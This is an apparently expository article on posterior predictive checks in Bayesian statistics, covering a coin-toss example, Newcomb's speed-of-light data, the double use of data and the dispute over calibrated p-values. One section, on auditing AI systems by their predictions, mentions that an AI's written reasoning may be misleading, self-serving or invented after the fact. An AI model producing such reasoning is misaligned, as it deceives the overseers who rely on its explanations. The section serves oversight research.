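# Posterior Predictive Checks: Auditing Probabilistic Models by Their Predictions Without Inspecting the Inference

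## Background: fitted models, their predictions and two ways to review them

A posterior predictive check tests a statistical model by its predictions. An analyst fits the model to data, simulates new datasets from the fitted model and compares them with the real one. If the real data have a feature that hardly any of the simulated datasets share, something in the model is wrong. The method belongs to Bayesian statistics, which uses probabilities to describe uncertainty about unknown quantities. *Bayesian Analysis Reporting Guidelines* (Kruschke, 2021) includes the check among the points to report for any Bayesian analysis.

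To run the check, a reviewer needs the data and the model's predictions, but not the code or mathematics behind those predictions. This also makes the method interesting outside statistics, for auditing AI systems that give conclusions without a derivation a person could follow.

### A coin and ten tosses

Suppose a coin lands heads 7 times in 10 tosses, and we want to predict the next toss. Let θ be the coin's unknown long-run share of heads.

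A Bayesian model of the coin consists of a prior and a likelihood. The prior is a probability distribution over the unknown quantities, or parameters, before the new data came in. The likelihood gives the probability of the data for each value of the parameters. Here θ is the only parameter. A uniform prior spreads probability evenly over every value of θ from 0 to 1, which suits an analyst who knows nothing about the coin. For the likelihood, the analyst assumes that the tosses are independent and that θ stays the same throughout. The probability of exactly 7 heads in 10 tosses is then 120 × θ⁷ × (1 − θ)³, where 120 is the number of possible orders of seven heads and three tails.

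Inference is the computation that combines the two parts. Bayes' theorem multiplies prior by likelihood at each value of θ and divides by a constant, so that the total comes to 1:

p(θ | y) = p(y | θ) × p(θ) / p(y)

The result, p(θ | y), is the posterior, the distribution over the parameters after taking the data y into account. The constant p(y) is the model's probability of seven heads before the coin is tossed. Under a uniform prior, every count from 0 to 10 heads is equally probable, so p(y) is 1/11 and the posterior density is 1320 × θ⁷ × (1 − θ)³. This is the Beta(8,4) distribution, whose two numbers are the counts of heads and tails with one added to each.

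| Value of θ | Prior density | Likelihood of 7 heads in 10 | Posterior density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.009 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.117 | 1.29 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.267 | 2.94 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.057 | 0.63 |

The ratio of two densities shows how much more credible one value is than another, although a density is not itself a probability. After the tosses, 0.7 is a little over twice as credible as 0.5. A fair coin is still quite plausible, and slightly more credible than it was at the start, because the tosses mostly made the extreme values less credible.

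To predict the next toss, the analyst averages the prediction from each value of θ, weighting each value by its posterior probability. This average is the posterior predictive distribution:

p(ỹ | y) = ∫ p(ỹ | θ) × p(θ | y) dθ

where ỹ stands for data not yet seen. For a single toss the integral is just the mean of Beta(8,4), so the probability of heads is 8/12, or about 0.67. That is slightly below the 0.7 in the data, since the uniform prior pulls the estimate a little towards one half.

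The averaging matters more for longer predictions. If θ is fixed at 0.7, the probability of ten heads in the next ten tosses is 2.8%, and the probability of three or fewer is 1.1%. Under the posterior predictive distribution, these probabilities are 5.5% and 6.3%. This distribution is wider because it includes the analyst's uncertainty about θ, and an analyst who ignored that uncertainty would be too quick to call the results of the next ten tosses surprising.

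### P-values and power

The coin example has not yet included a test. The usual terms for describing tests come from frequentist statistics, which assigns probabilities to data and treats the unknown quantity as fixed.

A p-value is the probability, if some hypothesis is true, of getting data at least as extreme as the data observed. If the coin is fair, the probability of seven or more heads in ten tosses is 176/1024, so the p-value is about 0.17. A smaller p-value means a worse fit between the data and the hypothesis. Many researchers by convention reject a hypothesis when its p-value is at most 0.05, so they would not reject the hypothesis that the coin is fair.

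The p-value of 0.17 describes how probable such data are if the coin is fair, though it is easily misread as the probability that the coin is fair. A probability about the coin itself needs a prior, and the posterior can supply one of this kind. Under Beta(8,4), the probability that θ is greater than one half is 0.89. So the same ten tosses leave an analyst fairly confident that the coin favours heads but unable to reject a fair coin. These results don't conflict, because only the posterior gives probabilities for θ given the data. Drug trials can use either approach. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) describes a success criterion of the form Pr(d > a | data) ≥ c, where d is the effect of the drug, a is the smallest effect that matters to patients and c is the certainty that the trial must reach.

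Power is the probability that a test rejects a model that is wrong in a given way. With ten tosses and a threshold of 0.05, the test of fairness rejects only when nine or ten heads come up, because eight heads gives a p-value of 0.055. The test's power is about 15% against a coin with θ = 0.7, 74% against one with θ = 0.9, and under 5% against one with θ = 0.6. A power figure therefore means little unless we know which error the test is supposed to catch. Power also increases with more data. With a hundred tosses, it rises to about 99% against θ = 0.7.

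Low power is a practical worry in medicine, where an important effect can fail to reach statistical significance because the trial was small. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a wider term, operating characteristics, for figures that summarise how a planned trial is likely to perform. The agency notes in *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), a short guide to its draft guidance for drug companies, that trial designers generally estimate these figures by simulation. Passing a test is reassuring only to the extent that the test had the power to detect the errors that matter.

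### Reviewing the inference, reviewing the predictions

Suppose an analyst tells a reviewer that the next toss will be heads with probability 8/12. The reviewer could retrace the inference by examining the prior and the likelihood and redoing the algebra that leads to Beta(8,4). Or the reviewer could skip the inference and compare the model's predictions with tosses of the coin. The two reviews need different materials and catch different faults.

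Retracing the inference is easy for the coin because the posterior has an exact formula. Most models in current use have no such formula, so analysts approximate the posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). A program takes a long random walk through the possible parameter values, spending more time where the posterior probability is high, so the values it visits approximate the distribution. Kruschke describes two problems. The walk can get stuck in an unrepresentative region, or it can be too short to give stable estimates. Analysts check for the first by running at least three separate walks and seeing whether they overlap. They check for the second with the effective sample size, which is the number of steps that remain after correcting for the similarity of neighbouring steps. Kruschke recommends at least 10,000 for stable limits on one common kind of interval.

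A reviewer of the inference therefore needs a good deal of material:

- the prior and the likelihood, in mathematics or in code, with reasons for the choice of prior
- the data and the complete analysis script, with software versions and the seeds of the random number generators, so that the reviewer can reproduce the run exactly
- the sampler diagnostics for every parameter or, where the analyst used some other method of approximation, an account of its inaccuracies
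- any derivation or written argument that connects these to the conclusion

Reviewers can use checklists to examine this material. Utrecht University's *WAMBS R Tutorial (using brms)*, a teaching guide to one such checklist, has the reviewer ask whether the walk has settled down and whether it stays settled after the analyst doubles its length. The FDA's draft guidance also asks companies to document their computations well enough for the agency to understand the key results and, if necessary, reproduce them, according to Xtalks' *FDA Draft Guidance Sets Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*.

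Kruschke cites a survey of 34 medical articles that compared several treatments with Bayesian methods, in which about 35% reported any measure of whether the sampler had converged and about 21% made their code available. In a broader survey of 99 applied Bayesian analyses, 57% did not report a convergence check. These figures suggest that a full review of the inference was often impossible even for ordinary statistical work, though they predate 2021 and practice may have improved since.

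A reviewer of the predictions needs only the predictions, the matching observations and a record of which observations the analyst used to fit the model. The predictions can be probabilities or simulated datasets, but they must concern quantities that somebody has observed or will observe. The record matters because a model has an advantage in predicting data it was fitted to. The reviewer doesn't need to see the prior, the code or the sampler. ArviZ's *Prior and Posterior predictive checks*, a chapter in the guide to a software library for Bayesian analysis, treats models as simplifications that nobody can fully trust and proposes judging them by how well their predictions agree with observations, domain knowledge or some other benchmark.

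The coin example shows why neither review can replace the other. Suppose the ten tosses came up as seven heads in a row and then three tails. A reviewer who retraces the inference will find no mistake, because the order of the tosses does not affect the posterior. A reviewer who compares predictions with data can notice that the model would rarely produce such a sequence, since only two of the 120 possible orders of seven heads and three tails change sides just once. The person tossing the coin may have changed their grip after the seventh toss.

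Now suppose instead that the tosses were unremarkable but the analyst forgot to add one to each count and reported Beta(7,3), with a 0.70 chance of heads. Anyone reading the code would quickly catch the mistake. Further tosses of the same coin, however many, would hardly reveal it. They would determine the coin's θ, but the right and wrong posterior densities differ by at most a factor of about two across the likely values of θ.

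Kruschke's guidelines accordingly ask for both kinds of evidence, with computational diagnostics in one step and the posterior predictive check in another. He also mentions an exception, "black box" models, which people use only for prediction and which have too many parameters and too complicated a structure for anyone to interpret meaningfully.

### When an AI system holds the theory

Large neural networks are black boxes of this kind. A reviewer who lacks the code for a clinical trial can ask for it, but the full record of an AI system's computation may be of no use even when it exists. Suppose that a system assigns probabilities to hypotheses about the world, either written out or implicit in its network. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that exact inference over such hypotheses generally means summing over an exponentially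 large number of alternatives. They propose training a neural network to approximate the result, but they expect the more precise answers to remain uninterpretable in general. They compare the system to a physicist who knows the equations for a flowing liquid but judges its motion by an intuition that is hard to put into words.

A reviewer could read the system's written reasoning, but could not tell from the text alone whether that reasoning produced the answer. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues accept that the part of their planned system that writes arguments may sometimes produce misleading or self-serving ones, and rely on a separate component to assess them. Checking predictions avoids part of this difficulty. If a system gives a 30% probability to each of a hundred events, a reviewer can count how many happened, and that count does not depend on whether the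 reasoning was sound, garbled or invented afterwards. This works only for claims with observable consequences.

The Scientist AI, which Bengio and colleagues described in 2025, is the AI proposal closest to the statistical setting. It would be non-agentic, meaning it would have no goals of its own, and it would output probabilities. It would use explanatory theories in place of values of θ, and answer a question by averaging the predictions of all the theories, each weighted by its posterior probability. That is a posterior predictive distribution. The prior favours short theories, and each extra bit in a theory's description halves its prior probability. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues state in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) that the trained network only approximates the posterior, and that the posterior can itself be mistaken if the data are thin or the prior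 is bad. A failed forecast could come from either source, much as with the coin. The system is still under construction, and the 2026 paper gives requirements but no finished algorithm for the first stage, which turns raw text into training data.

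## How a posterior predictive check is run

A reviewer who notices that seven heads followed by three tails is odd for independent tosses has made a rough predictive check. The formal version uses simulation and counting instead of an impression.

### The procedure

1. Draw one value of the parameters, θ, from the posterior. An analyst who used MCMC already has a stock of such draws.
2. With that value, simulate a replicated dataset, yʳᵉᵖ, of the same size as the real one.
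3. Compute the test quantity T on the replicated dataset. T can be any number that summarises a dataset, such as its smallest value.
4. Repeat many times, with a new draw of θ each time.
5. Compute T on the real data, y, and see where it falls among the replicated values.

The analyst can show the result as a histogram of the replicated values with a line at the observed one, or reduce it to the posterior predictive p-value:

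p = Pr(T(yʳᵉᵖ) ≥ T(y) | y) = ∫∫ 1[T(yʳᵉᵖ) ≥ T(y)] × p(yʳᵉᵖ | θ) × p(θ | y) dyʳᵉᵖ dθ

1[…] equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so in practice the integral is the share of replicated datasets whose T is at least as large as the observed one. A p-value near 0 means that hardly any replicated datasets reach the observed value, and one near 1 means that nearly all do. Both suggest misfit. Gelman (2014), in *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks*, interprets the p-value directly as the probability that replicated data will be more extreme than the observed data. Neither this p-value nor a classical one is the probability that the model is true, but only the classical one is uniformly distributed when the model is correct.

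All the observations in a replicated dataset share one value of θ. If an analyst drew a new θ for every toss of the coin, the probability of ten heads in ten tosses would be 1.7% instead of 5.5%, because each toss would independently have an 8/12 chance of heads.

The analyst also has to decide which features of the data every replication must share, such as the sample size. In *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies*, Gelman, Meng and Stern (1996) call these auxiliary statistics. The choice can change the result. Suppose T is the number of times the coin changes sides, which is 1 for seven heads followed by three tails. If replications share only the number of tosses, about 10% of them have a T of 1 or less. If they must also contain exactly seven heads, the share falls to 1.7%.

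### Newcomb's measurements of the speed of light

In 1882 Simon Newcomb timed light over 7,442 metres, 66 times. He recorded each time as a deviation from 24,800 nanoseconds, so an entry of 28 means 24,828 nanoseconds. The textbook *Bayesian Data Analysis*, by Gelman, Carlin, Stern and Rubin, uses these data to teach posterior predictive checks, and *Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values* (Hjort, Dahl and Steinbakk, 2005) revisits the example. Two of the entries are −44 and −2, and the other 64 lie between 16 and 40.

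The model treats the measurements as independent draws from a normal distribution with unknown mean μ and standard deviation σ. Its prior is uniform over μ and the logarithm of σ. The 66 values have a mean of 26.2 and a variance of 115.5, and their squared deviations from the mean add up to 7,505.

This model's posterior has an exact form, so the analyst can sample from it directly. The analyst first draws a number c from the chi-squared distribution with 65 degrees of freedom and sets σ² = 7,505/c. If c is 60, then σ² is 125 and σ is 11.2. Next the analyst draws μ from a normal distribution with mean 26.2 and standard deviation 11.2/√66, or 1.4. If μ is 25.0, the replicated dataset is 66 draws from a normal distribution with mean 25.0 and standard deviation 11.2. The analyst then records the dataset's smallest value, its variance or whatever other quantity the check uses.

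| Test quantity | Newcomb's data | Range of about 95% of replications | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | −44 | −12 to 10 | 1.00 |
| Variance | 115.5 | 70 to 190 | 0.50 |
| Mean | 26.2 | 22 to 30 | 0.50 |

The check on the minimum fails badly. Fewer than one replicated dataset in two million would contain a value as low as −44. An analyst who wanted to keep such outliers in the data would need a distribution with heavier tails than the normal.

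The check on the variance passes, and it would have passed for any 66 numbers that were not all the same. A replicated variance equals σ² × c′/65, where c′ is drawn independently from the same chi-squared distribution as c. Since σ² is 7,505/c, the replicated variance is 115.5 × c′/c. It exceeds the observed variance whenever c′ exceeds c, which happens exactly half the time. Fitting the model already matches σ to the variance of the data, so comparing variances cannot reveal a misfit. The match is misleading here because the two outliers raise the standard deviation from 5.1 to 10.7, and most replicated datasets look much more scattered than the bulk of Newcomb's measurements. *BDA lecture 8a*, Aki Vehtari's slides for a course on the textbook, gives the variance as an example of a bad test quantity for a normal model.

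Replications also cannot reveal a systematic error in the data, because the model that generates them is fitted to those data. The accepted speed of light corresponds to 33.0 on Newcomb's scale, while the posterior puts μ between about 23.6 and 28.9, probably because his apparatus or procedure had such an error.

### Test quantities that depend on the parameters

Sometimes the natural measure of misfit is the distance between the data and the model's parameters. Gelman and colleagues extended the check to such measures, which they call discrepancies and write D(y, θ). The p-value becomes

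p = Pr(D(yʳᵉᵖ, θ) ≥ D(y, θ) | y)

For each posterior draw, the analyst computes D on both the real data and the replicated data, using the same θ. The value on the real data, called the realized discrepancy, varies from draw to draw, so the analyst plots each pair as a point, with the realized value on the horizontal axis and the replicated value on the vertical axis. The p-value is the share of points above the diagonal.

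After rejecting the model for Newcomb's data because of its tails, the textbook tests whether the model at least describes the middle of the data, and whether that middle is symmetric. The realized discrepancy is the distance from μ to the sixth-largest measurement, 36, minus the distance from μ to the sixth-smallest, 20. This is (36 − μ) − (μ − 20), or 56 − 2μ, so it equals 6 if μ is 25 and 1 if μ is 27.5. The textbook reports a p-value of 0.26 from 200 simulations and concludes that chance could easily explain the asymmetry. Hjort and colleagues repeated the calculation with a million simulations and got 0.208. An estimate from 200 simulations has a standard error of about 0.03, so the gap is unremarkable, but an analyst can easily avoid it by running more simulations. Hjort and colleagues also dispute the conclusion, arguing that nobody can tell whether 0.208 is surprising without knowing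 how the p-value behaves under a correct model.

Discrepancies matter most where no classical test exists. Gelman and colleagues describe a brain scan in which detectors around the head count gamma rays in 22,464 bins, and the analyst reconstructs an image that cannot have negative values. Misfit is usually measured by the chi-squared discrepancy, the sum over the bins of (observed − expected)²/variance. For the best-fitting image it was about 30,000. The model could hardly produce more than 23,000, so it clearly failed. But a better model might have given 22,000 or 20,000, and the analyst would then have had no standard for judging the result, because the right reference distribution depends on the number of free parameters, which is unclear for a continuous, non-negative image. Gelman (2017) recalls that problems like this led him to formalise predictive checks. The p-value for testing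 a model depended on unknown parameters, so he averaged over them.

They also applied the method to deaths among insured people aged 35 to 64, with a model in which the death rate rises faster and faster with age. When they measured misfit against the best-fitting curve, the p-value was 16% if they simulated from that curve alone and 10% if they simulated from the whole posterior. The realized discrepancy, which measures misfit against each posterior draw in turn, gave 6.3%. They tentatively suggest that this lower figure points to a fault in the prior, which was uniform over all curves of the permitted shape, and not necessarily in the likelihood.

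A realized discrepancy can also be much more forgiving than a classical test. In another example from Gelman and colleagues, a linear model with 200 parameters and 250 observations has a minimum chi-squared of 80, where 50 would be normal. The classical test puts this three standard deviations above the expected value, with a p-value below 0.005, while the realized discrepancy puts it one standard deviation above, with a p-value of about 0.16. They argue that an excess of 30 is small beside 250 observations and may not harm practical conclusions. That is reasonable if the aim is to predict similar data, but less so if it is to find out whether the likelihood is right.

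### From Guttman to Gelman, Meng and Stern

Irwin Guttman introduced the idea in 1967. He compared the observed data with the distribution of a future observation, given the data already in hand. In 1980 George Box proposed a different comparison, between the observed data and what the model predicted before it had seen any data at all. This is the prior predictive distribution:

p(y) = ∫ p(y | θ) × p(θ) dθ

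In a passage quoted in the Princeton lecture notes *Posterior Predictive Checks*, Box argued that statisticians should estimate parameters with Bayes' theorem but criticise models with frequentist reasoning. Bayarri and Berger (2000) praise his p-value for resting on a proper probability calculation, but say its main weakness for checking a model is that it depends on the prior. In the coin example, the uniform prior makes every count of heads equally probable, so no count could be surprising. Box's check cannot be run on Newcomb's data, because a prior spread evenly over all values of μ does not add up to 1 and so gives no probability distribution for the data.

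Donald Rubin formally defined the posterior predictive check in 1984 as a comparison of the observed data with replications from the fitted model. Gelman and colleagues describe these replications as the data that would appear if someone repeated the experiment tomorrow with the same unknown θ that produced today's data. Box's replications instead draw a new θ from the prior each time. Gelman remembers telling Rubin, his thesis adviser, about getting a comparison distribution for a chi-squared statistic by averaging over the posterior, and Rubin pointing out that this was a posterior predictive check. Several journals rejected the paper that followed before it appeared in 1996.

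Prior predictive checks are now also used to test the prior before the data come in. The manual for Stan, a programming language for Bayesian models, treats prior and posterior predictive checks as one method that conditions either on no data or on the observed data. Schad, Betancourt and Vasishth (2019), in *Toward a principled Bayesian workflow in cognitive science*, begin their workflow with the prior check and compare its simulations with expert knowledge of the field. In an air pollution example from Vehtari's slides, a vague prior implied concentrations of fine particles so extreme that the density of a neutron star fits on the same axis.

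### What a check is for

Gelman and Shalizi (2011), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, regard a predictive check as an attempt to falsify a model. Simulation shows what data should look like under the model's assumptions, and data that look different count against those assumptions. They assume that every model in social science is false and that enough data would show it, so they run checks to learn how a particular model fails and whether the failure would undermine the conclusions they care about. In their view, a high p-value is weak support for a model unless the check would probably have produced a low one if the model were false.

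They prefer plots to p-values because a plot can show the direction of a misfit as well as its presence. In a study of American state legislatures, Gelman and a co-author first assumed that redrawing the electoral districts shifted the bias between the parties by a constant amount. A graph of the fitted model against the data showed that bias persisted from one election to the next much more strongly where nobody had redrawn the districts. They changed the model and concluded instead that redistricting mainly reduced the existing bias, whichever party it favoured.

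Some Bayesians object that a model can be rejected only in favor of another model. Mark Schervish wrote in 1995 that pure significance tests, which compare a model with data but not with another model, "have no role to play in the Bayesian framework". He argued that the parameter space should contain every distribution the analyst is willing to consider, so rejecting all of it would mean giving up on probability models altogether. In his view, an analyst who has other distributions in mind should add them and compute a posterior over the larger set.

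Gelman and Shalizi reply that nobody can write down such a set. There are always specifications the analyst has not thought of, and adding a "none of the above" hypothesis does not solve the problem, because it would change the posterior substantially even if someone could work out its likelihood. Within an incomplete set, the posterior settles on the best approximation available, which may be a poor one. The coin's posterior, which ignores the order of the tosses, could not reveal a change of grip unless the analyst had allowed for one in advance. Gelman and Shalizi also point to physics around 1900, when anomalies such as Mercury's orbit had made it clear that Newtonian theory had serious problems, although no replacement existed yet.

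The reply seems right for any simplified model, and nearly all models are simplified. The two sides differ less in practice than in principle, however. When a check fails, Gelman and Shalizi usually build a larger model that contains the old one as a special case, as Schervish recommends. A failed check shows that they need a larger model, but it doesn't provide that model or the probability that the old one was adequate.

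### What an outside reviewer needs

Someone who had no part in the analysis can run all of this with a short list of materials:

- the observed data in full, so that the reviewer can compute any test quantity
- replicated datasets in full, or access to a simulator that produces them
- a statement of what the replications hold fixed
- for a realized discrepancy, the value of θ behind each replicated dataset and the formula for D

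None of these reveals how the analyst fitted the model. The reviewer can use one batch of replicated datasets for any number of test quantities, and with a thousand datasets the standard error of a p-value is at most 0.016. A simulator is better than a fixed batch because the reviewer can generate more datasets when a result is borderline. Realized discrepancies require the most, because the reviewer must be able to interpret the model's parameters. Otherwise, the reviewer can use only test quantities computed from the data alone.

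## Why checking a model on its own data favours the model

A reviewer who has the full data and a simulator can compute a p-value for any test quantity, but may not know how to interpret it, because the analyst has used the observations twice, once to find the posterior and once to judge the replications drawn from it. Statisticians call this the double use of data. The posterior favours parameter values that make the observed data probable, so the replications tend to resemble those data even when the model is wrong.

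The effect is extreme for the coin when the test quantity is the number of heads. After seven heads in ten tosses, 56% of replicated datasets have at least seven heads. After ten heads in ten tosses, the posterior is Beta(11,1), and 52% of replicated datasets have ten heads again. However many heads come up, the p-value never falls below one half. Bayarri and Berger (2000), in *P Values for Composite Null Models*, show that with many tosses this p-value settles close to one half for any value of θ, and they call the answer completely useless.

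A p-value is easiest to interpret when it is calibrated, meaning uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 if the model is correct. A correct model then gives a p-value of 0.05 or less in 5% of datasets. A p-value is conservative if a correct model gives small values less often than that. Covington and Miller (2025) describe posterior predictive checks as the most common technique for criticising Bayesian models, and note that the p-values from these checks are well known not to be uniform. Two small examples with exact solutions show why.

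### One observation and a vague prior

Suppose an analyst has one observation y from a normal distribution with unknown mean θ and standard deviation 1. The prior for θ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation A, and the test quantity is y.

Write w for A²/(1 + A²), which is close to 1 when the prior is vague. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior for θ is normal with mean wy and variance w. A replicated observation adds its own noise, with variance 1, so it has mean wy and variance 1 + w. The real observation lies y − wy above that mean, which equals y/(1 + A²). Dividing this distance by the standard deviation of the replications gives

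p = Pr(yʳᵉᵖ ≥ y | y) = Φ(−y / √((1 + A²)(1 + 2A²)))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

With A = 10, the square root is about 142. Before seeing the data, the analyst expected y to be within about 20 of zero. If y turns out to be 200, the replications centre on 198 and the p-value is 0.08. For a p-value of 0.025, y would have to be about 279.

If the model is correct, y is normal with mean 0 and variance 1 + A², so Z = y/√(1 + A²) is standard normal and the p-value is Φ(−Z/√(1 + 2A²)). Dividing by √(1 + 2A²) moves the p-value towards one half, and a vaguer prior (larger A) moves it closer.

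| Prior standard deviation A | Range of the p-value in 95% of datasets | Probability of p ≤ 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.026 to 0.974 | 4.8% |
| 1 | 0.129 to 0.871 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 0.445 to 0.555 | practically 0 |
| 100 | 0.494 to 0.506 | practically 0 |

A calibrated p-value would range from 0.025 to 0.975. The p-value comes close to that range when the prior alone nearly determines θ, because the observation then hardly moves the posterior. Analysts often choose vague priors so that the data mostly determine the posterior, but in this example a vague prior means the model cannot fail the check.

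### A p-value that cannot fall below 0.12

In the example above, θ could take any value, so a large y was only an unusual draw from the prior. Bayarri and Berger also work through a case where the likelihood is wrong. The model treats n observations as draws from a normal distribution with mean exactly 0 and unknown variance σ². The prior is proportional to 1/σ², a standard choice when the analyst has no information about σ. The test quantity is the absolute value of the sample mean, |x̄|, which should be large if the true mean is not 0.

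The posterior for σ² depends on the data only through the sum of squares, Σx². This equals n(s² + x̄²), where s² is the average squared deviation from the sample mean. Given σ, the mean of a replicated dataset is normal with mean 0 and variance σ²/n. Averaging over the posterior turns this into a t distribution with n degrees of freedom, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal, scaled by √((s² + x̄²)/n). The p-value is therefore

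p = Pr(|tₙ| ≥ √n × |x̄| / √(s² + x̄²))

The observed mean appears in both the numerator and the denominator of |x̄|/√(s² + x̄²), so this ratio stays below 1 however large the mean becomes. The p-value therefore stays above Pr(|tₙ| ≥ √n). This lower bound is about 0.29 for two observations, 0.12 for four, just under 0.05 for six and 0.01 for ten. With five or fewer observations, the p-value cannot fall to 0.05, however strong the evidence against a mean of zero.

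Suppose the four observations are 9, 10, 10 and 11. They could plausibly come from a distribution centred on 0 only if its spread were very large, and the fit makes it large, with σ around 10. The mean of four observations then has a standard error of about 5, so the observed mean of 10 is only two standard errors from 0, and the p-value is 0.117. Multiplying all four observations by a thousand would not change the p-value, because σ would grow by the same factor. The ordinary t-test, which measures the spread around the sample mean instead of around 0, gives a p-value of 0.00015.

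A single outlier can have the same effect. In the course slides *Lecture 9*, Bayarri, Berger and colleagues (2012) took ten draws from a standard normal distribution, changed the largest to 8, and checked the maximum under a normal model with unknown mean and variance. The posterior predictive p-value was 0.104. The outlier had raised the standard deviation of the data from about 1.2 to 2.8, so 8 no longer looked extreme. A version of the check that removes the maximum's influence on the fit gave a p-value of 0.00006. Newcomb's value of −44 was easy to detect partly because 65 other measurements limited how much it could widen the fitted distribution.

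### Limits on false alarms, and conservatism in large samples

Meng (1994) proved in *Posterior Predictive p-Values* that, if the model is correct, a posterior predictive p-value at or below α occurs with probability at most 2α. A threshold of 0.05 therefore produces false alarms in at most 10% of datasets.

The factor of 2 can be derived from the classical p-value that the analyst could compute if θ were known. That p-value would be uniform, and the posterior predictive p-value is its average over the posterior for θ. Suppose this average is at most α in a share b of all cases. Then the classical p-value also averages at most α over those cases. But a uniform variable averages at least b/2 over any share b of cases, because its smallest values, those from 0 to b, average b/2. So b/2 is at most α, and b is at most 2α.

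The limit applies when the parameters are drawn afresh from the prior and the data from the model each time, and it need not hold for one fixed value of θ. In the example with a single observation and A = 10, a true θ of 300 would give a p-value of about 0.02 nearly every time, although such a θ is practically impossible under the prior. Meng also found that the false alarm rate is often close to α but below it, and in almost every example Gelman has seen, it is below α. The theorem sets no lower limit on the rate, so a check that never rejects anything would still satisfy it.

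Conservatism can persist however much data the analyst collects. Robins, van der Vaart and Ventura (2000), in *Asymptotic Distribution of P Values in Composite Null Models*, studied models with a fixed number of parameters, independent observations and a test quantity that is approximately normal in large samples. Let r be the share of the test quantity's variance that the estimates of the parameters account for. Their result for a correct model can then be written as

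p ≈ 1 − Φ(τZ), with τ² = (1 − r)/(1 + r)

where Z is again a standard normal variable. The p-value is calibrated in large samples only if r is 0, which happens when the average of the test quantity does not depend on the parameters. Otherwise τ is below 1 and the p-value crowds towards one half. In the single-observation example, r equals w, and the formula gives the exact factor found above, 1/√(1 + 2A²).

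This also explains why the floor in Bayarri and Berger's example drops as n grows. Under their model, the sample mean centres on 0 for every value of σ, so r is 0 in large samples. Extra data do not lower the floor when the test quantity follows the estimated parameter.

One of their examples is a regression. The model relates an outcome to a known variable v, and the test quantity measures how strongly the outcome moves with another variable, w, that the model omits. Here r is the square of the correlation between v and w. The formula gives these frequencies for a correct model:

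| Correlation of v and w | How often p ≤ 0.05 | How often p ≤ 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 1.7% | 19% |
| 0.9 | 1 in 5 million | 1.9% |
| 0.99 | practically never | 1 in 100 billion |

A p-value of 0.25 is therefore unremarkable if v and w are unrelated, but overwhelming evidence against the model if their correlation is 0.99. The correlation is a property of the study design, and Robins and colleagues point out that analysts rarely report it. They also show that as the correlation approaches 1, the posterior predictive check loses so much power that it becomes less likely to reject a wrong model than a calibrated test is to reject a correct one.

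The formula also applies to the check on the asymmetry of Newcomb's measurements, where Hjort and colleagues found a p-value of 0.208. The realized discrepancy averages 0 under the model for every μ and σ, but Robins and colleagues show that the check is still conservative because the posterior for μ depends on the same measurements. For this discrepancy τ is about 0.5, so a correct normal model would give a p-value of 0.208 or less in only about 5% of datasets. The asymmetry is therefore harder to attribute to chance than the textbook suggested.

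Averaging over the posterior favours the model more than simulating from the single best estimate of the parameters does. Both methods use the data twice, but averaging widens the distribution of the replications, so the observed value looks more ordinary and the p-value is more conservative. In the example with four observations, the lowest possible p-value is 0.12 with averaging and 0.046 with the single best estimate.

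### When the problem disappears

Using the data twice does no harm if the test quantity is ancillary, meaning that its distribution is the same for every value of the parameters. Then the replicated test quantities have the same distribution however closely the posterior fits the data, and the p-value is calibrated.

The skewness of a sample is ancillary in a normal model, because changing the mean or standard deviation shifts or stretches the data without making them lopsided. In Bayarri and Berger's example, dividing the sample mean by s gives an ancillary quantity. The posterior predictive p-value then equals the ordinary t-test's, so for the observations 9, 10, 10 and 11 it falls from 0.117 to 0.00015, although the model and the posterior are the same. Similarly, once the replications must contain exactly seven heads, every order of the coin tosses is equally probable for any θ, which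 is why the check on the number of changes of side gave 1.7% with the number of heads fixed and 10% without.

Exactly ancillary quantities are rare in complicated models, and Bayarri and Berger warn that suitable substitutes may be hard to find. In large samples, a test quantity whose average does not depend on the parameters is enough. The problem also disappears if the analyst knows the parameters accurately from another source, as in the first row of the table for the vague prior.

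### The dispute over uniform p-values

Statisticians agree on this mathematics but disagree about whether it is a defect. Bayarri and Berger think it is, arguing that a measure is not very useful without a common interpretation across problems, which uniformity supplies. Robins and colleagues agree, and compare an uncalibrated p-value to a temperature of 30 degrees reported without a scale, which could be hot or below freezing.

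Bayarri and colleagues also argue that missing a seriously wrong model is worse than wrongly rejecting a good one. After a wrong rejection, the analyst spends some time looking for alternatives and may return to the original model, but after a miss, nobody looks for alternatives. They consider posterior predictive checks "extremely dangerous" unless the test quantity is nearly ancillary.

Gelman rejects both the criticism and the phrase "double use of data". In his view, the p-value is a conditional probability given the data, so it uses the data once. The epidemiologist Sander Greenland replied that the data plainly appear twice in the formula, in the posterior and in the threshold that the replications must reach. He compared the procedure to testing a classifier on the data used to build it, which exaggerates its accuracy. Both descriptions are accurate, and the p-value behaves the same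 way whichever one is used.

Gelman's more substantial argument treats the p-value as a probability about replicated data. Over many cases with a correct model and a p-value of 0.4, the next dataset's test quantity would exceed the current one 40% of the time. In that sense the p-values are calibrated as forecasts, even though they are not uniformly distributed, as calibrated p-values would be. In the example of a single observation with a vague prior, the p-value is nearly always close to one half, and a second observation from the same θ would exceed the first about half the time.

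Gelman (2013), in *Two simple examples for understanding posterior p-values*, defends low power in one case and criticises it in another. He defends it for the single observation with A = 100 and y = 500. The observation is five standard deviations from what the prior implied, but the posterior predictive p-value is 0.486. Recalibrating the p-value to be uniform under the prior gives 0.0000003, which would normally lead an analyst to reject the model. Gelman thinks the recalibrated figure is misleading, because the posterior for θ is centred on 499.95 with a standard deviation of 1, which is just what a sensible analyst would conclude from the observation. Changing A from 50 to 5,000 barely alters that posterior, but it moves the recalibrated p-value from about 10⁻²³ to 0.46. He does not want a measure of fit that reacts so strongly to a part of the model with almost no influence on the conclusions.

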